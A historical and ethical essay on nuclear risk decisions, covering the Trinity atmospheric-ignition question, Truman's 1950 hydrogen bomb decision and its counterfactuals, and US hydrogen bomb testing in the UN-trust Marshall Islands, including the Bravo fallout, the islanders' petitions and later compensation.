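Bethe considered the question of atmospheric ignition closed well before the first atomic test, code-named Trinity, in New Mexico on July 16, 1945. Enrico Fermi, one of the leading physicists there, jokingly took bets on whether the air would burn. Compton's account was more dramatic, as the novelist Pearl Buck reported it in 1959 after interviewing him for *The American Weekly*. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton and Oppenheimer feared a German bomb and decided to continue while they tried to measure the danger. Compton would let the project proceed only if the calculated chance of disaster was below three in a million.

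Horgan takes a different figure from the same interview, writing that Compton approved the test after calculating that the odds were slightly less than one in three million. The limit in the Nautilus version is three in a million, nine times as high. The physicist H. C. Dudley revived the three-in-a-million story in 1975, and Bethe replied that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Bethe's objection that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities". Bethe had been slightly more guarded soon after the war, when Time reported him telling a Senate committee that it seemed "extremely unlikely" that atomic bombs would ignite the air or the sea.

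Bethe argued that the laws of physics either allow the air to burn or do not. But a probability can still express confidence in a calculation, and physicists make mistakes. Bethe recalled that in 1942 the group thought an atomic bomb might very easily ignite liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and later found it very difficult. That error happened to be on the safe side. Bethe also said Compton never saw his calculations or Konopinski's. LA-602 gives no overall probability of disaster. If Compton did use a figure, it probably reflected his own confidence in other people's work.

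If he accepted a chance of three in a million, though, the risk amounted to about 7,000 expected deaths, since about 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945. At one in three million, it amounted to fewer than 800. Commanders accepted losses of that size throughout the war, but without risking the existence of everyone else, including all future generations.

Compton, a laboratory director, had no authority to accept such a risk for humanity. The president could perhaps have accepted it for Americans, but nobody could accept it for Brazilians or Swedes, and secrecy ruled out asking them. Buck also quotes Compton as saying it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Compton at least gave the danger its proper weight, but Germany had surrendered two months before the test. The physicists' best defense is that they had ruled the danger out, so there was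 no such risk for anyone to accept. If they had thought only that the danger was small enough, they would have needed permission that nobody had the authority to give.

### The scientists' advice

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, and President Harry Truman announced it on September 23. Herbert York (1975) recalls in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that most atomic scientists had expected the Soviets to need four or five years. The Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one, but most officials and members of Congress reacted to it as if it were a great surprise. In the previous two years, communists had taken power in Czechoslovakia and China, and Soviet forces had blockaded Berlin.

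Most of the proposed responses were to build more and better atomic bombs. One was to develop the hydrogen bomb as fast as possible. This weapon, then known as the Super, would use an atomic bomb to ignite fusion in deuterium. Teller had promoted the idea for years. His allies included Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that ran the American nuclear program.

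The commission consulted its panel of scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired. Eight of the nine members met on October 29 and 30. The committee recommended more work on atomic weapons for battlefield use and strongly favored "boosting", in which a little fusion fuel makes a fission bomb more efficient (General Advisory Committee, 1949). The members were plainly not opposed to nuclear weapons in general. They also thought that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the Super within five years. York stresses that estimate because critics later accused Oppenheimer of exaggerating the technical difficulties.

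The members objected to the destruction the weapon would cause. Once designers had solved the problem of ignition, they could make the explosion as large as they liked by adding cheap deuterium. The committee expected a bomb hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones, able to devastate hundreds of square miles, and thought that using it would kill vast numbers of civilians. All eight members hoped the world could avoid developing it, and agreed that an all-out effort would be wrong "at the present moment".

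Members of the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, wanted an unqualified commitment not to build the hydrogen bomb. Their annex said that the danger to mankind wholly outweighed any military advantage and that the bomb "should never be produced". Fermi and Isidor Rabi condemned the bomb even more strongly in a separate annex, calling it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But they paired their refusal with a proposal to invite other countries to join a pledge against such weapons, and the commission understood their refusal to be conditional on a Soviet pledge.

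At the 1954 hearing on his security clearance, excerpted in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer qualified the word "never", saying the committee had told the commission that its opposition could not be unqualified and permanent. But when counsel read the annex back to him, he agreed that it opposed the program itself, not just a crash program.

The commissioners split three to two in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), sent to Truman on November 9. The chairman, David Lilienthal, and two colleagues recommended against developing the bomb at that time. Lilienthal argued that the existing atomic stockpile already deterred the Soviet Union and that the Super would deepen Americans' misplaced faith in such weapons. Henry Smyth added that the government could reverse a refusal more easily than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Strauss and Gordon Dean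 wanted to approach Moscow secretly about international control and to build the bomb if that failed.

### The case for going ahead

Dean feared that a public renunciation would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly and shake the confidence of Western Europe. Strauss (1949) made the fuller case on November 25 in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, arguing that the United States must be as completely armed as any possible enemy. He thought Soviet scientists were able to build the bomb and might have started years earlier. He did not expect "a government of atheists" to hold back on moral grounds, or the Kremlin to believe an American promise. He also answered Smyth by warning that if Washington renounced the bomb, reversing that decision during a crisis might look like a declaration of hostile intent.

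The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) called sole Soviet possession of the hydrogen bomb "intolerable" and said that American restraint would not stop others from developing it. They thought it imperative to find out whether the bomb would work, and suggested that having it might deter war. They dismissed the social, psychological and moral objections in one sentence, saying that military considerations decisively outweighed them.

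Teller had made his case to Fermi as early as October 1945. He wrote that if the hydrogen bomb was possible, Americans could only delay it by some years. He thought international control would be more stable if governments knew the full extent of the danger. But the majority of the advisory committee believed mankind would be far better off without a demonstration that the weapon worked.

Opponents of the Super compared a world in which both countries had it with one in which neither did, while its advocates compared shared possession with a Soviet monopoly. Fear of a monopoly depended heavily on guesses about Soviet progress. A Defense Department memorandum that the State Department later published advised that "we can only assume" the Russians might be as far along as the Americans. On that reasoning, greater uncertainty about the Soviet program strengthened the case for building the bomb.

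### What Truman decided

Truman announced his decision on January 31, 1950. In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) said it was "part of my responsibility as Commander in Chief" to see that the country could defend itself against any aggressor. He had therefore directed the commission to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until the world had a satisfactory plan for the international control of atomic energy.

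In these two sentences Truman argues from duty to means, relying on the means principle when he says "accordingly." But the responsibility he named was to defend his own country, a duty every head of government has. Although he said the work would be consistent with his program for peace and security, he claimed no special right for the United States as a guardian of world order. On his reasoning, the Soviet leadership was equally entitled to build the bomb.

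Truman's word "continue" also made the start of a major program sound like the upkeep of an existing one. American scientists had studied the Super for seven years, but York notes that the work had never had a high priority and had produced no practical result.

In a letter to Lilienthal the same day, kept in the *President's Secretary's Files*, Truman (1950) directed the commission to determine whether a thermonuclear weapon was technically feasible. *NSC 68*, a National Security Council strategy review that Truman ordered at the same time, opens by asking whether a program to determine feasibility would prejudge the more fundamental decisions about the weapon. The advisory committee had already given most of the answer in October, when it said that nobody could establish that a design worked without building and exploding its essential parts. A successful feasibility study would therefore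 end with a working hydrogen explosion. In *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950), written that August, Los Alamos scientists still could not say whether any thermonuclear weapon was feasible.

### Would Stalin have held back?

Fermi and Rabi thought it highly probable that the United States could detect another country's test even without inspectors, and that American atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate with. The majority added that building the Super would not deter the Soviets from building their own. None of these arguments depended on trusting the Soviets, although both groups hoped that an American example might do some good.

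Soviet evidence has since made that hope look faint. *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* (Goncharov, 1996) shows that the program was well under way by 1949. On March 13, 1948, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb, gave a Soviet agent in London a detailed description of the Super as its designers then imagined it. A translation reached Stalin on April 20, and on June 10 the Soviet government ordered its weapons laboratory to study whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible. That autumn Andrei Sakharov, then a young theorist, conceived a design with alternating layers of uranium and deuterium, known as the Layer Cake.

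So American restraint in 1950 would have come too late to prevent Soviet research. Goncharov's history also shows how closely Soviet leaders watched the United States. They read Fuchs's documents as direct evidence that the Americans might be making major advances, although the American work had low priority. On February 26, 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement, the Soviet government ordered the construction of a Layer Cake bomb. The timing suggests that the announcement helped speed up the Soviet work.

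In his memoirs, Sakharov wrote that Stalin and his secret police chief, Lavrenti Beria, understood what the weapon could do and that nothing could have dissuaded them from building it. He thought they would have taken an American renunciation for a trick, or for a sign of weakness to exploit. According to *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990), he dismissed the agreement that Fermi and Rabi had proposed. Sakharov knew the program from inside, and he had become a famous opponent of the Soviet regime, so he had no reason to flatter the hawks in Washington or excuse the Kremlin. But in 1950 he was a physicist in his twenties with no part in Stalin's political decisions, and the United States never offered to renounce the weapon, so his view is an informed judgment about what Stalin would have done.

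### What waiting would have cost

A country can safely hold back when its rival does not, provided it can catch up in time. York, who became the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory in 1952, tried to work out whether the United States could have caught up. He started with the tests each country actually carried out.

| Date | Country | Test | Yield | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1952 | United States | Mike | 10 megatons | First true hydrogen bomb design, with liquid fuel |
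| November 1952 | United States | King | 500 kilotons | Very large fission bomb |
| August 1953 | Soviet Union | Joe 4 | A few hundred kilotons | Layer Cake, partly fusion |
| March 1954 | United States | Bravo | 15 megatons | Hydrogen bomb design adaptable for delivery by aircraft |
| November 1955 | Soviet Union | RDS-37 | 1.6 megatons by later figures | First true Soviet hydrogen bomb |

A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT, and the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima released about 0.015 megatons. Mike used an idea that Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had found in 1951, which allowed a small fission explosion to ignite a fusion explosion of almost any size. Joe 4 did not use it. *Sakharov's H-bomb* disputes the common belief that the Soviets were only ten months behind, because the gap between tests of comparable designs was three years.

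York then imagined that Truman had followed the committee's advice but Stalin had ignored the example. In what York called the worst plausible case, the Americans start a crash program in response to the partly thermonuclear Soviet explosion of August 1953, and the Soviets test a true hydrogen bomb in 1955, as they did in reality. If the Americans need as long as they actually needed after January 1950, they test their own in April 1956. York thought they would probably have been somewhat faster, because they would have had better computers and the results of the boosting program. Either way, the two countries finish within months of each other. It usually takes several years to go from a test device to a large stockpile, and the United States had more production capacity. In the meantime, it would have had a large stock of atomic bombs and could have built weapons like King.

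York considered a longer Soviet delay more likely. The Mike test had shown Soviet scientists that a much better design existed, and York thought its fallout might have given them clues. He estimated that without the test they would have built their first true hydrogen bomb in 1957 or 1958, after the American one. He also described a best case, in which neither country discovered the idea until Dwight Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, and the two leaders agreed not to build the weapon. He thought the odds of this were much less than even, but that the benefit would have been worth a small risk.

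York's longer delay is open to doubt. Goncharov found that Fuchs's papers described an early two-stage scheme, in which radiation from one explosion compressed a second unit, and that Sakharov noted the basic two-stage idea in January 1949. The Soviets may therefore not have needed Mike's example. Yuli Khariton, who led their weapons laboratory, later said that they had learned nothing useful from Mike's fallout. But Sakharov did not return to the idea for five years, and by then Mike had shown that something much better was possible.

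The American side of the reconstruction also has a weakness. Teller and Ulam found their solution during the last calculations for the 1951 George test, which the government had added in response to the first Soviet bomb. If Truman had declined to pursue the Super, George might never have taken place, and nobody can say when another team would have had the same idea. York also judged the danger mainly by counting weapons. He said little about how Western Europe would have reacted if the Soviets had tested a hydrogen bomb first, which was one of Dean's fears.

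Sakharov's testimony makes York's best case very unlikely, but it barely changes his worst plausible case, which already assumed that Stalin would go ahead. A more serious objection is that York had the benefit of hindsight. He knew that the Soviets would need until 1955, whereas Truman's advisers were telling him that the Soviets might already be level with the United States. A president could reasonably have sacrificed a great deal to avoid that uncertainty. But the committee had told the government in October 1949 that atomic bombs would suffice for retaliation even if the Soviets got the Super first, and that judgment did not depend on knowing the Soviet timetable.

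### How the new danger became an inherited one

Mike exploded three days before the presidential election of 1952. *Truman announces U.S. has developed hydrogen bomb* covers Truman's last State of the Union message, in January 1953, in which he told Congress about the new weapon. Eisenhower took office two weeks later and inherited a danger that Truman had not faced three years earlier. Stalin died in March, and his successors took over the Soviet program. Strauss, who had urged Truman to create the danger, was chairman of the commission by that September. After the Soviet test, Strauss (1953) helped Eisenhower manage the danger by advising him on what the test meant and on whether governments might agree to put nuclear materials under United Nations control.

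When Truman considered building the Super in 1950, the alternative was a world in which nobody knew whether it would work. From 1955, when both countries had the bomb, an American president who gave it up would have left it in Soviet hands, the situation the Joint Chiefs had called intolerable. Britain, China and France, which tested hydrogen bombs in 1957, 1967 and 1968, could each truthfully say that they had not created the danger.

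In testimony in Polenberg (2002), *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Fermi said of the hydrogen bomb that he had thought one should "try to outlaw the thing before it was born". Asked in 1965 about talks to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, Oppenheimer answered that it was twenty years too late, and that governments should have held them the day after Trinity.

### The five questions

The physicists took the safer course on the ignition problem by calculating before they tested. In 1950 the government had several alternatives to the Super and knew about most of them. Bethe had proposed very large fission bombs such as King as a substitute. Even Dean and Strauss had recommended a secret approach to Moscow first, though Strauss left it out of his letter to Truman two weeks later. The government never made that approach, which might well have failed. But trying it would have done little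 harm, and work on atomic bombs could have continued in the meantime.

Whether the Super lowered the risk depends on what would have happened without it. It looks protective if the alternative was a long Soviet monopoly, but in York's worst plausible case the United States would have trailed by only a few months. The commission's members thought that Super bombs might not greatly increase the area the United States could destroy by 1956. They also warned that the largest bombs might have to travel by ship, which could leave the United States more vulnerable to them than Russia was. The advocates' fear was reasonable, but they had little evidence that building the bomb would make their own country safer, and even less that it would make the rest of the world safer.

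People who had no part in the rivalry bore some of the danger. On November 9, the commissioners told Truman that perhaps ten Super bombs might dangerously pollute the earth's atmosphere. Sixteen days later, Strauss reported that new studies put the number at many hundreds. The revision was reassuring, but it also showed how little anyone had known about the effects when the commissioners advised Truman. Testing was also dangerous. Fallout from Bravo reached inhabited atolls in the Marshall Islands. *Sakharov's turning point* (2014) describes the precautions for RDS-37, which included a white bomber and a large parachute to give the crew time to escape. Sakharov recounts in his memoirs that the blast still killed a small girl in a nearby settlement and a soldier in a trench.

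A handful of officials and advisers agreed to the Super, nearly all of them in secret. The advisory committee had asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement about the weapon, but Truman's letter to Lilienthal instead restricted further official information. When a reporter asked Truman whether he supported Senator Brien McMahon's call for a nationwide debate, he advised the reporter to read a statement by the secretary of state. No foreign population had a vote. The government did not ask Americans for their view either, although they could read about the weapon before Truman announced his decision. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* mentions a long article in the *New York Times* on January 18.

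No outside body could stop either country, because United Nations talks on atomic control had stalled and both governments had a veto in the Security Council. Even the scientists who built the bombs had no say in how they were used. At the banquet after the RDS-37 test, Sakharov proposed a toast that such devices should explode only over test sites and never over cities. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the officer in charge of the test, replied with a coarse joke. Sakharov understood him to mean that the scientists' job was to make the weapon and that others would decide how to use it.

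## Nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands under a United Nations trust

The Marshall Islands are a chain of low coral atolls in the central Pacific, where about 11,000 people lived in 1954. Between 1946 and 1958 the United States exploded 67 nuclear devices there, including the hydrogen bombs Mike and Bravo. The United States governed the islands under United Nations supervision, not as its own territory, so the islanders could complain to the United Nations and the American government had to answer them in front of other states. Its representatives replied that world peace required the tests.

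### The agreement of 1947

The United States began nuclear testing in the Marshall Islands before the trust was established. Truman approved Bikini atoll as a test site in January 1946, while American forces still occupied the islands they had taken from Japan. In February the military governor, Commodore Ben Wyatt, asked Bikini's 167 inhabitants to leave temporarily for the good of mankind. They left, and the Navy exploded two atomic bombs at the atoll in July. Truman had approved the site before Wyatt asked, so the islanders' agreement resembled the "sort of sanction" that Castlereagh had hoped to get from smaller states.

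American military leaders wanted to annex the islands, but Truman settled on a strategic trust, the only one the United Nations ever created. A trust territory was a former colony or mandate that one state governed under United Nations supervision, with a duty to prepare its people for self-government or independence. The General Assembly oversaw the ordinary trusts, while the strategic one was overseen by the Security Council, where the United States had a veto.

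Article 5 of the trusteeship agreement, in the UN Security Council's *21 (1947). Resolution of 2 April 1947* (1947), required the United States to ensure that the territory helped maintain international peace and security. The article allowed it to build bases and fortifications, station armed forces and use local volunteers for this purpose, but did not mention weapons tests. Article 6 obliged the United States to protect the inhabitants' health and to protect them "against the loss of their lands and resources". Article 13 let it close areas for security reasons and decide how far United Nations supervision applied inside them. Under Article 15, nobody could change or end the agreement without American consent.

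Other governments had little power to negotiate these terms. The United Nations' *Article 83*, a digest of practice under that article of the Charter, records that the American delegate would not vote against amendments he disliked, because his government was both a party to the agreement and a member of the body approving it. But he pointed out that his government could still withdraw the draft. The Security Council rejected a proposal that would have let it alter or end the agreement on its own. Nobody seems to have consulted the islanders about the agreement.

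The trusteeship agreement gave the United States both a role in keeping world peace and a duty of care toward the Marshall Islanders, but it had no rule for what should happen if the two conflicted.

### Bravo

The United States set off Bravo at Bikini on March 1, 1954. The explosion yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so because its designers had wrongly assumed that the heavier of the two kinds of lithium in the fuel would add little. The fireball sucked up pulverized coral, which the wind carried east and dropped as radioactive ash on Rongelap, about 100 miles away, and later on Utrik, about 300 miles away. The people of Rongelap kept drinking water contaminated by the ash. American ships and aircraft evacuated them after two days, and the people of Utrik a day later.

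The ash fell on 236 islanders, on 28 American servicemen at a weather station, and on the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. The boat was outside the zone the United States had told ships to avoid. Its radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. American officials attributed his death to hepatitis, while his Japanese doctors blamed the radiation.

The State Department's *Marshallese Petition* (1954) blamed a shift in the wind. The explosion was unexpectedly large, but the wind direction was less of a surprise. Task force records show that forecasts had become less favorable the night before, with air at some altitudes moving toward Rongelap, but the commanders went ahead. In 1946 the Navy had temporarily moved Rongelap's people as a precaution against bombs hundreds of times smaller, but it did not move them in 1954.

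### What the islanders asked for

On April 20, 1954, eleven members of a committee that acted for the Marshallese Congress between sessions petitioned the United Nations, and a hundred other citizens also signed. The signers included a judge, a medical practitioner, teachers and businessmen. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Petition from the Marshallese People* (1954) shows that they took care to praise the American administration as the most agreeable they had known. They described the injuries on Rongelap and Utrik, including burns, nausea, hair loss and low blood counts, and said that nobody could promise a complete recovery.

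The petitioners took the loss of land as seriously as the injuries, writing that land was "the very life of the people" for the Marshallese. Japan had taken the best parts of six atolls for fortifications, and the islanders had recovered only one island. The United States was keeping Kwajalein Island for military use and had moved the people of Bikini and Enewetak off their atolls for the tests.

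Their first request was that all tests in the area stop immediately. The second was a fallback, to apply if the tests "should be judged absolutely necessary" for the eventual well-being of everyone in the world, and if nobody could stop them or move them elsewhere. In that case, the petitioners asked the authorities to:

- take every possible precaution, and move people and their valuables to a safe distance before each explosion
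- teach everyone in the area how to protect themselves
- set aside enough money to pay for land, houses and possessions if people had to move
- train Marshallese health workers to detect and avoid the dangers.

The petitioners' fallback position was close to a lesser-evil justification. They would accept a harmful act if it was necessary for the good of the whole world and no less harmful site was available. They did not say who should judge whether the tests met these conditions. It is also unclear how freely they offered this position, because several of them worked for the administration they were complaining about.

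### The American answer

The United States completed its test series while officials considered the petition. It exploded three more bombs after April 20. The last exploded on May 14, local time, the same date that appears on the official American reply.

The State Department sent the first draft of that reply to New York on May 6. The draft expressed great regret and called the islanders' suggestions eminently reasonable, but could not promise to stop the tests. It said the United States would not be conducting them if careful study had not shown "that they were required in the interests of general peace and security". It added that the petitioners had rightly implied this. But they had only described what would follow if someone judged the tests necessary. American officials revised the draft substantially before publishing the reply, according to the State Department's *The United States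 position regarding the petition of certain Marshall Islands inhabitants*.

In July, the case came before the Trusteeship Council, the United Nations body that examined reports and petitions from trust territories. *Press Release #1932* (Sears, Midkiff and Heine, 1954) sets out both the American position and the islanders' request. Mason Sears, the American representative, said that nobody could reasonably want the Soviet Union to be the only country testing nuclear weapons. "At issue therefore is not the right to conduct these experiments," he continued, but only whether the authorities had taken due precaution.

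That "therefore" skips a step. The need to keep up with the Soviet Union may be a reason to test somewhere, but it does not give a state the right to test on land it holds in trust for other people. Sears tried to justify the choice of site by saying that nowhere else under American jurisdiction would have been less dangerous. This has some force, since a hydrogen bomb exploded in Nevada would have endangered far more people. But it also means that the Marshallese bore the risk because they were few and lived far from the voters the bombs were meant to defend.

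The UN Trusteeship Council's *Examination of conditions in the Trust Territory of the Pacific Islands* contains an account by Frank Midkiff, the high commissioner who governed the territory. He told the Council that the people of Bikini and Enewetak had freely agreed to move. He also said the Bikinians could not eat the fish on Rongerik, their first new home, where a fire destroyed much of the vegetation. They then spent eight months in the Navy's care on Kwajalein, which he thought had made them "somewhat indolent", before moving to Kili, which had no lagoon to fish in.

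Dwight Heine, the superintendent of schools and one of the petition's main drafters, spoke for the islanders. He noted that New York banned firecrackers on the Fourth of July and suggested that the hydrogen bomb, as a super-firecracker, needed super-safety rules. Although the petition was directed against the American government, Heine attended as a guest of the State Department and a member of the American delegation. An American official afterward praised him as an effective spokesman for both the islanders and the United States.

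### Three draft resolutions

The Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, accused the United States of driving people from their land by force and leaving them hungry. Sears answered that the Soviet Union had approved the trusteeship agreement in 1947, when everyone knew about the first tests at Bikini, and had not objected for years. This was a fair answer to Moscow. Sears also said that the Security Council had accepted official notice of the later tests as a matter of course. But the *Article 83* digest records that the Council never considered the closing of Bikini and Enewetak, although the United States had notified it. The Council's silence is weak evidence of consent because the United States held a veto there, and it is no substitute for the islanders' own consent.

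New Zealand's delegate, Leslie Munro, defended the choice of site by saying that the two islands used for the explosions had never been inhabited and were little more than sand spits, according to the Press' *Marshall Island H-Bomb Tests* (1954). The petitioners, however, had complained about what happened downwind.

The Council considered three drafts. Gerig, the State Department official responsible for dependent territories, reported the votes in the memorandum *Trusteeship Council Action on the Marshallese Petition Concerning Nuclear Tests*.

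| Draft | What it proposed | Committee vote | Council vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | The United States should stop testing in the territory | 1 to 3, 2 abstentions | 1 to 9, 2 abstentions |
| India | The International Court of Justice should advise whether the tests were lawful, with no further tests until it did | 2 to 3, 1 abstention | 2 to 7, 3 abstentions, on the main paragraphs |
| Belgium, Britain and France | The United States should take precautions if it considered more tests necessary | 3 to 3 | 9 to 3 |

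The UN Trusteeship Council adopted the third draft as resolution 1082 on July 15, according to its *Petition from the Marshallese people* (1954). The majority was Australia, Belgium, Britain, China, El Salvador, France, Haiti, New Zealand and the United States, according to Hansard (1954), the record of the British Parliament. India, Syria and the Soviet Union voted against.

The resolution recommended every precaution the petitioners had requested, and the United States accepted it. The petitioners had allowed for tests that were absolutely necessary for everyone in the world, without saying who would decide this. The resolution instead allowed for tests that the United States considered necessary for world peace and security, so the state that wanted to create the risk would also decide whether it was justified.

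Six of the nine governments in the majority, including the United States, administered trust territories. The other six members of the Council, which administered none, split three to three. Britain had also begun testing atomic bombs in Australia. This does not show that the nine voted in bad faith, and the Soviet Union was not a disinterested critic either. But the vote reflected the views of the governments that ran trust territories more than those of the people who lived in them.

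### The opinion nobody requested

India's draft would have referred the legal question to the International Court of Justice. Syria's delegate supported the idea because the Court could decide on grounds that were not solely political. India said it would raise the matter again in the General Assembly, and American officials began preparing to stop it.

Gerig, in *Legal Questions re Reference of Marshall Islands Nuclear Tests to ICJ*, asked the State Department's lawyers directly how sound the American position was. Meeker (1954), in *Reference of Legal Questions re Marshall Islands Nuclear Tests to ICJ*, replied that much would depend on how the question to the Court was worded. He wrote that the overall position was "not invincible" and that the government should make every effort to keep the problem away from the Court.

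The State Department's *India's Proposed Move to Have the General Assembly Seek an Advisory Opinion* told American delegates to say that the United States had a clear right to test and that consulting the Court was unnecessary. Privately, the department was less confident, warning that political factors might influence the judges and that the United States would not want to ignore even an advisory opinion. India did not raise the issue in the Assembly that year. Seven years later, when officials were again considering tests in the territory, the Atomic Energy Commission's *Nuclear Tests in the Trust Territory of the Pacific Islands* (1961) recorded doubt that the United States "would be able to win the case".

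These papers show that the government publicly claimed a clear right to conduct the tests while privately avoiding the one body that could have judged the claim. They do not prove that the tests were illegal, since lawyers often advise clients to avoid a legal challenge they would probably survive.

### The petition of 1956

The Marshallese committee wrote again on March 9, 1956, after officials announced another series of tests. *Petitions of the Marshallese and Related Actions* (McCool, 1956) reproduces the letter. The committee repeated its 1954 requests and reported that the United States had ignored the first and met the second to some degree. The United States was housing and treating the Rongelap people well, but they were still living on a small island at Majuro. The owners of Bikini and Enewetak had received neither their land nor any payment for it.

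The same file contains a draft of the American response, which comes closer than any other document in this case to arguing that the United States' responsibility permitted the tests. It said that the United States had a responsibility to all the peoples of the free world to keep its power to deter aggression at a maximum. Borrowing the petitioners' phrase, it therefore called further tests "absolutely necessary" for the well-being of all the people of the world. The draft ended by calling the United States' sense of responsibility as trustee the highest possible, "conditioned only by its broader responsibility for world peace and security".

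The first responsibility came from an agreement with written duties to identifiable people. The draft named no source or limit for the broader responsibility, yet assumed that it should prevail. Article 83 of the Charter suggests otherwise, because it applies the basic aims of trusteeship, including the inhabitants' advancement, to strategic areas too. The draft also moved from a responsibility toward the free world to a claim about everyone's well-being, even though the Marshallese had just explained that their own well-being was suffering.

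The draft was much stronger on precautions. The warning area would contain no inhabited islands, radiation monitors with two-way radios would be on 16 islands, and aircraft would track the radioactive clouds. Evacuation plans were ready, and most of the bombs would be smaller than those of 1954. Public criticism had probably made the tests safer, though it did not stop them.

V. K. Krishna Menon of India argued that no country should test in a trust territory, because it belonged to no state and was the responsibility of the United Nations as a whole. He also called for an end to Soviet tests. On March 29 the Council approved a resolution accepting the new series of tests with safeguards. India, the Soviet Union, Burma and Syria opposed it. Fifty of the 67 tests took place after the July 1954 vote.

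### The legal debate of 1955

Emanuel Margolis attacked the tests in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1955, and Myres McDougal and Norbert Schlei defended them in the same volume. McDougal summarized both sides in an editorial, *The Hydrogen Bomb Tests and the International Law of the Sea* (1955).

Margolis mainly argued that the warning area around the tests violated freedom of the seas. After Bravo, the United States had enlarged the area it warned ships to avoid to 400,000 square miles, nearly the size of Texas and California combined. He held that freedom of the seas was absolute, apart from two kinds of police power. The first came from custom and applied everywhere, and the second came from treaties and bound only their signatories. He argued that neither allowed a state to warn others away from so much open ocean. He also argued that the tests broke the rules against polluting international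 waters and air, and violated the Charter and the trusteeship agreement.

McDougal answered that the law of the sea had always grown out of what states came to accept, rather than working from a fixed list of rules and exceptions. One state claims some use of the ocean, and others tolerate or resist the claim. Fishing and navigation are also claims, with no automatic priority over the rest. States had accepted customs zones, conservation areas and temporary closures for naval exercises in this way. No existing rule covered hydrogen bombs, so he proposed asking whether the claim was reasonable in its circumstances, the test he thought governments and courts had applied to all such conflicts.

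McDougal thought the American claim met that standard because it was temporary, sought no monopoly of trade or fish, and had interfered only slightly with fishing and hardly at all with shipping. He compared the nuclear tests to self-defense, which can excuse much more drastic acts when the need is great and no alternative exists. He argued that the world had no effective arms control and that the free nations needed weapons that could deter an attack or answer one.

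McDougal was persuasive about the sea. If freedom of the seas were absolute, as Margolis argued, ordinary naval gunnery practice would be hard to justify. Later law also moved toward a standard of reasonableness. In 1958 a United Nations conference adopted a convention requiring states to use the high seas with reasonable regard for the interests of others, and it referred the question of nuclear tests to the General Assembly.

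His application of the test is much less convincing. He measured the harm by the ships that had to stay out of the warning area, but Bravo did its worst damage through fallout, which spread well beyond the much smaller warning area in force that day. AALCO, a legal organization of Asian and African governments, says Japanese shops put up posters promising that they sold no radioactive fish. Customers stayed away anyway, and fishermen were ruined. *Compensation for Japanese Injured in Bikini Incident* (Drumright, 1954) reports that Japan put its total losses at slightly over $7 million, including about $800,000 in direct damage.

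McDougal's system also depends on reciprocity. A government tolerates another's naval exercise partly because it will want the same tolerance later. The Marshallese had no navy, weapons program or state, so they would never need such tolerance themselves. Hansson's condition that people exposed to a risk should gain from a fair system of risk-taking would be difficult to meet here. And if preparing for self-defense justifies closing part of the ocean, the Soviet Union could close an equal part on the same grounds. McDougal appealed to the values of a free world society, but a government that rejected those values had no reason to accept a rule that depended on them.

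The editorial mentions the trusteeship only in a footnote, which says that Margolis thought the tests violated it. It treats Bikini and Enewetak simply as territory under American jurisdiction. India, however, wanted to ask the Court whether that jurisdiction extended to testing hydrogen bombs.

The text of the agreement gives some support to both sides, and no court ever ruled on whether it allowed the tests. In favor of the tests, Article 5 sets a broad duty to make the territory contribute to peace, and Article 3 gives the United States full powers of administration. The Security Council also knew when it approved the agreement that American forces had already tested there. Against the tests, Article 5's list of what the United States may do "to this end" includes bases and troops but not explosions. Even if that list is read generously, Article 3 makes the full powers subject to the rest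 of the agreement, including the duties to protect health and land. The agreement may therefore have allowed some weapons tests but not those that emptied two atolls and contaminated others.

### Claims and payments

Sears told the Council in July 1954 that everyone exposed had recovered, and the State Department's draft had reported no medical reason to expect permanent effects on their general health. Both turned out to be wrong. Most of the Rongelap children who were under ten in 1954 later developed thyroid growths. In 2010 scientists at the National Cancer Institute estimated that fallout from all the tests would cause about 170 additional cancers among some 25,000 Marshallese. In the most exposed group, the 82 people from Rongelap and neighboring Ailinginae, they attributed more than half of the expected cancers to radiation.

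In August 1954 the US Mission to the United Nations (1954) warned Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that failing to compensate and protect the islanders would expose the United States to political attack from the Soviets and others. Japan, which could negotiate as a sovereign state, received $2 million in January 1955, though the United States did not admit legal liability. The people of Bikini and Enewetak waited until late 1956, when they received $325,000 and $175,000 respectively, mostly in trust funds. Congress approved $950,000 for the exposed people of Rongelap in 1964, ten years after Bravo.

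The Rongelap people returned home in 1957 but left again in 1985 because they feared the remaining radiation. Some Bikinians went back around 1970, but the United States removed them in 1978 after tests showed that they were absorbing too much radioactive cesium from local food.

A larger settlement came into force in 1986, when the Marshall Islands became self-governing in free association with the United States. The American government provided $150 million, which the Marshallese government accepted as full settlement of all claims, past and future. A Nuclear Claims Tribunal then assessed the damage. It awarded about $2.3 billion for lost and contaminated land on four atolls but, short of money, paid less than $4 million of it. It paid most of the roughly $96 million it awarded for personal injuries.

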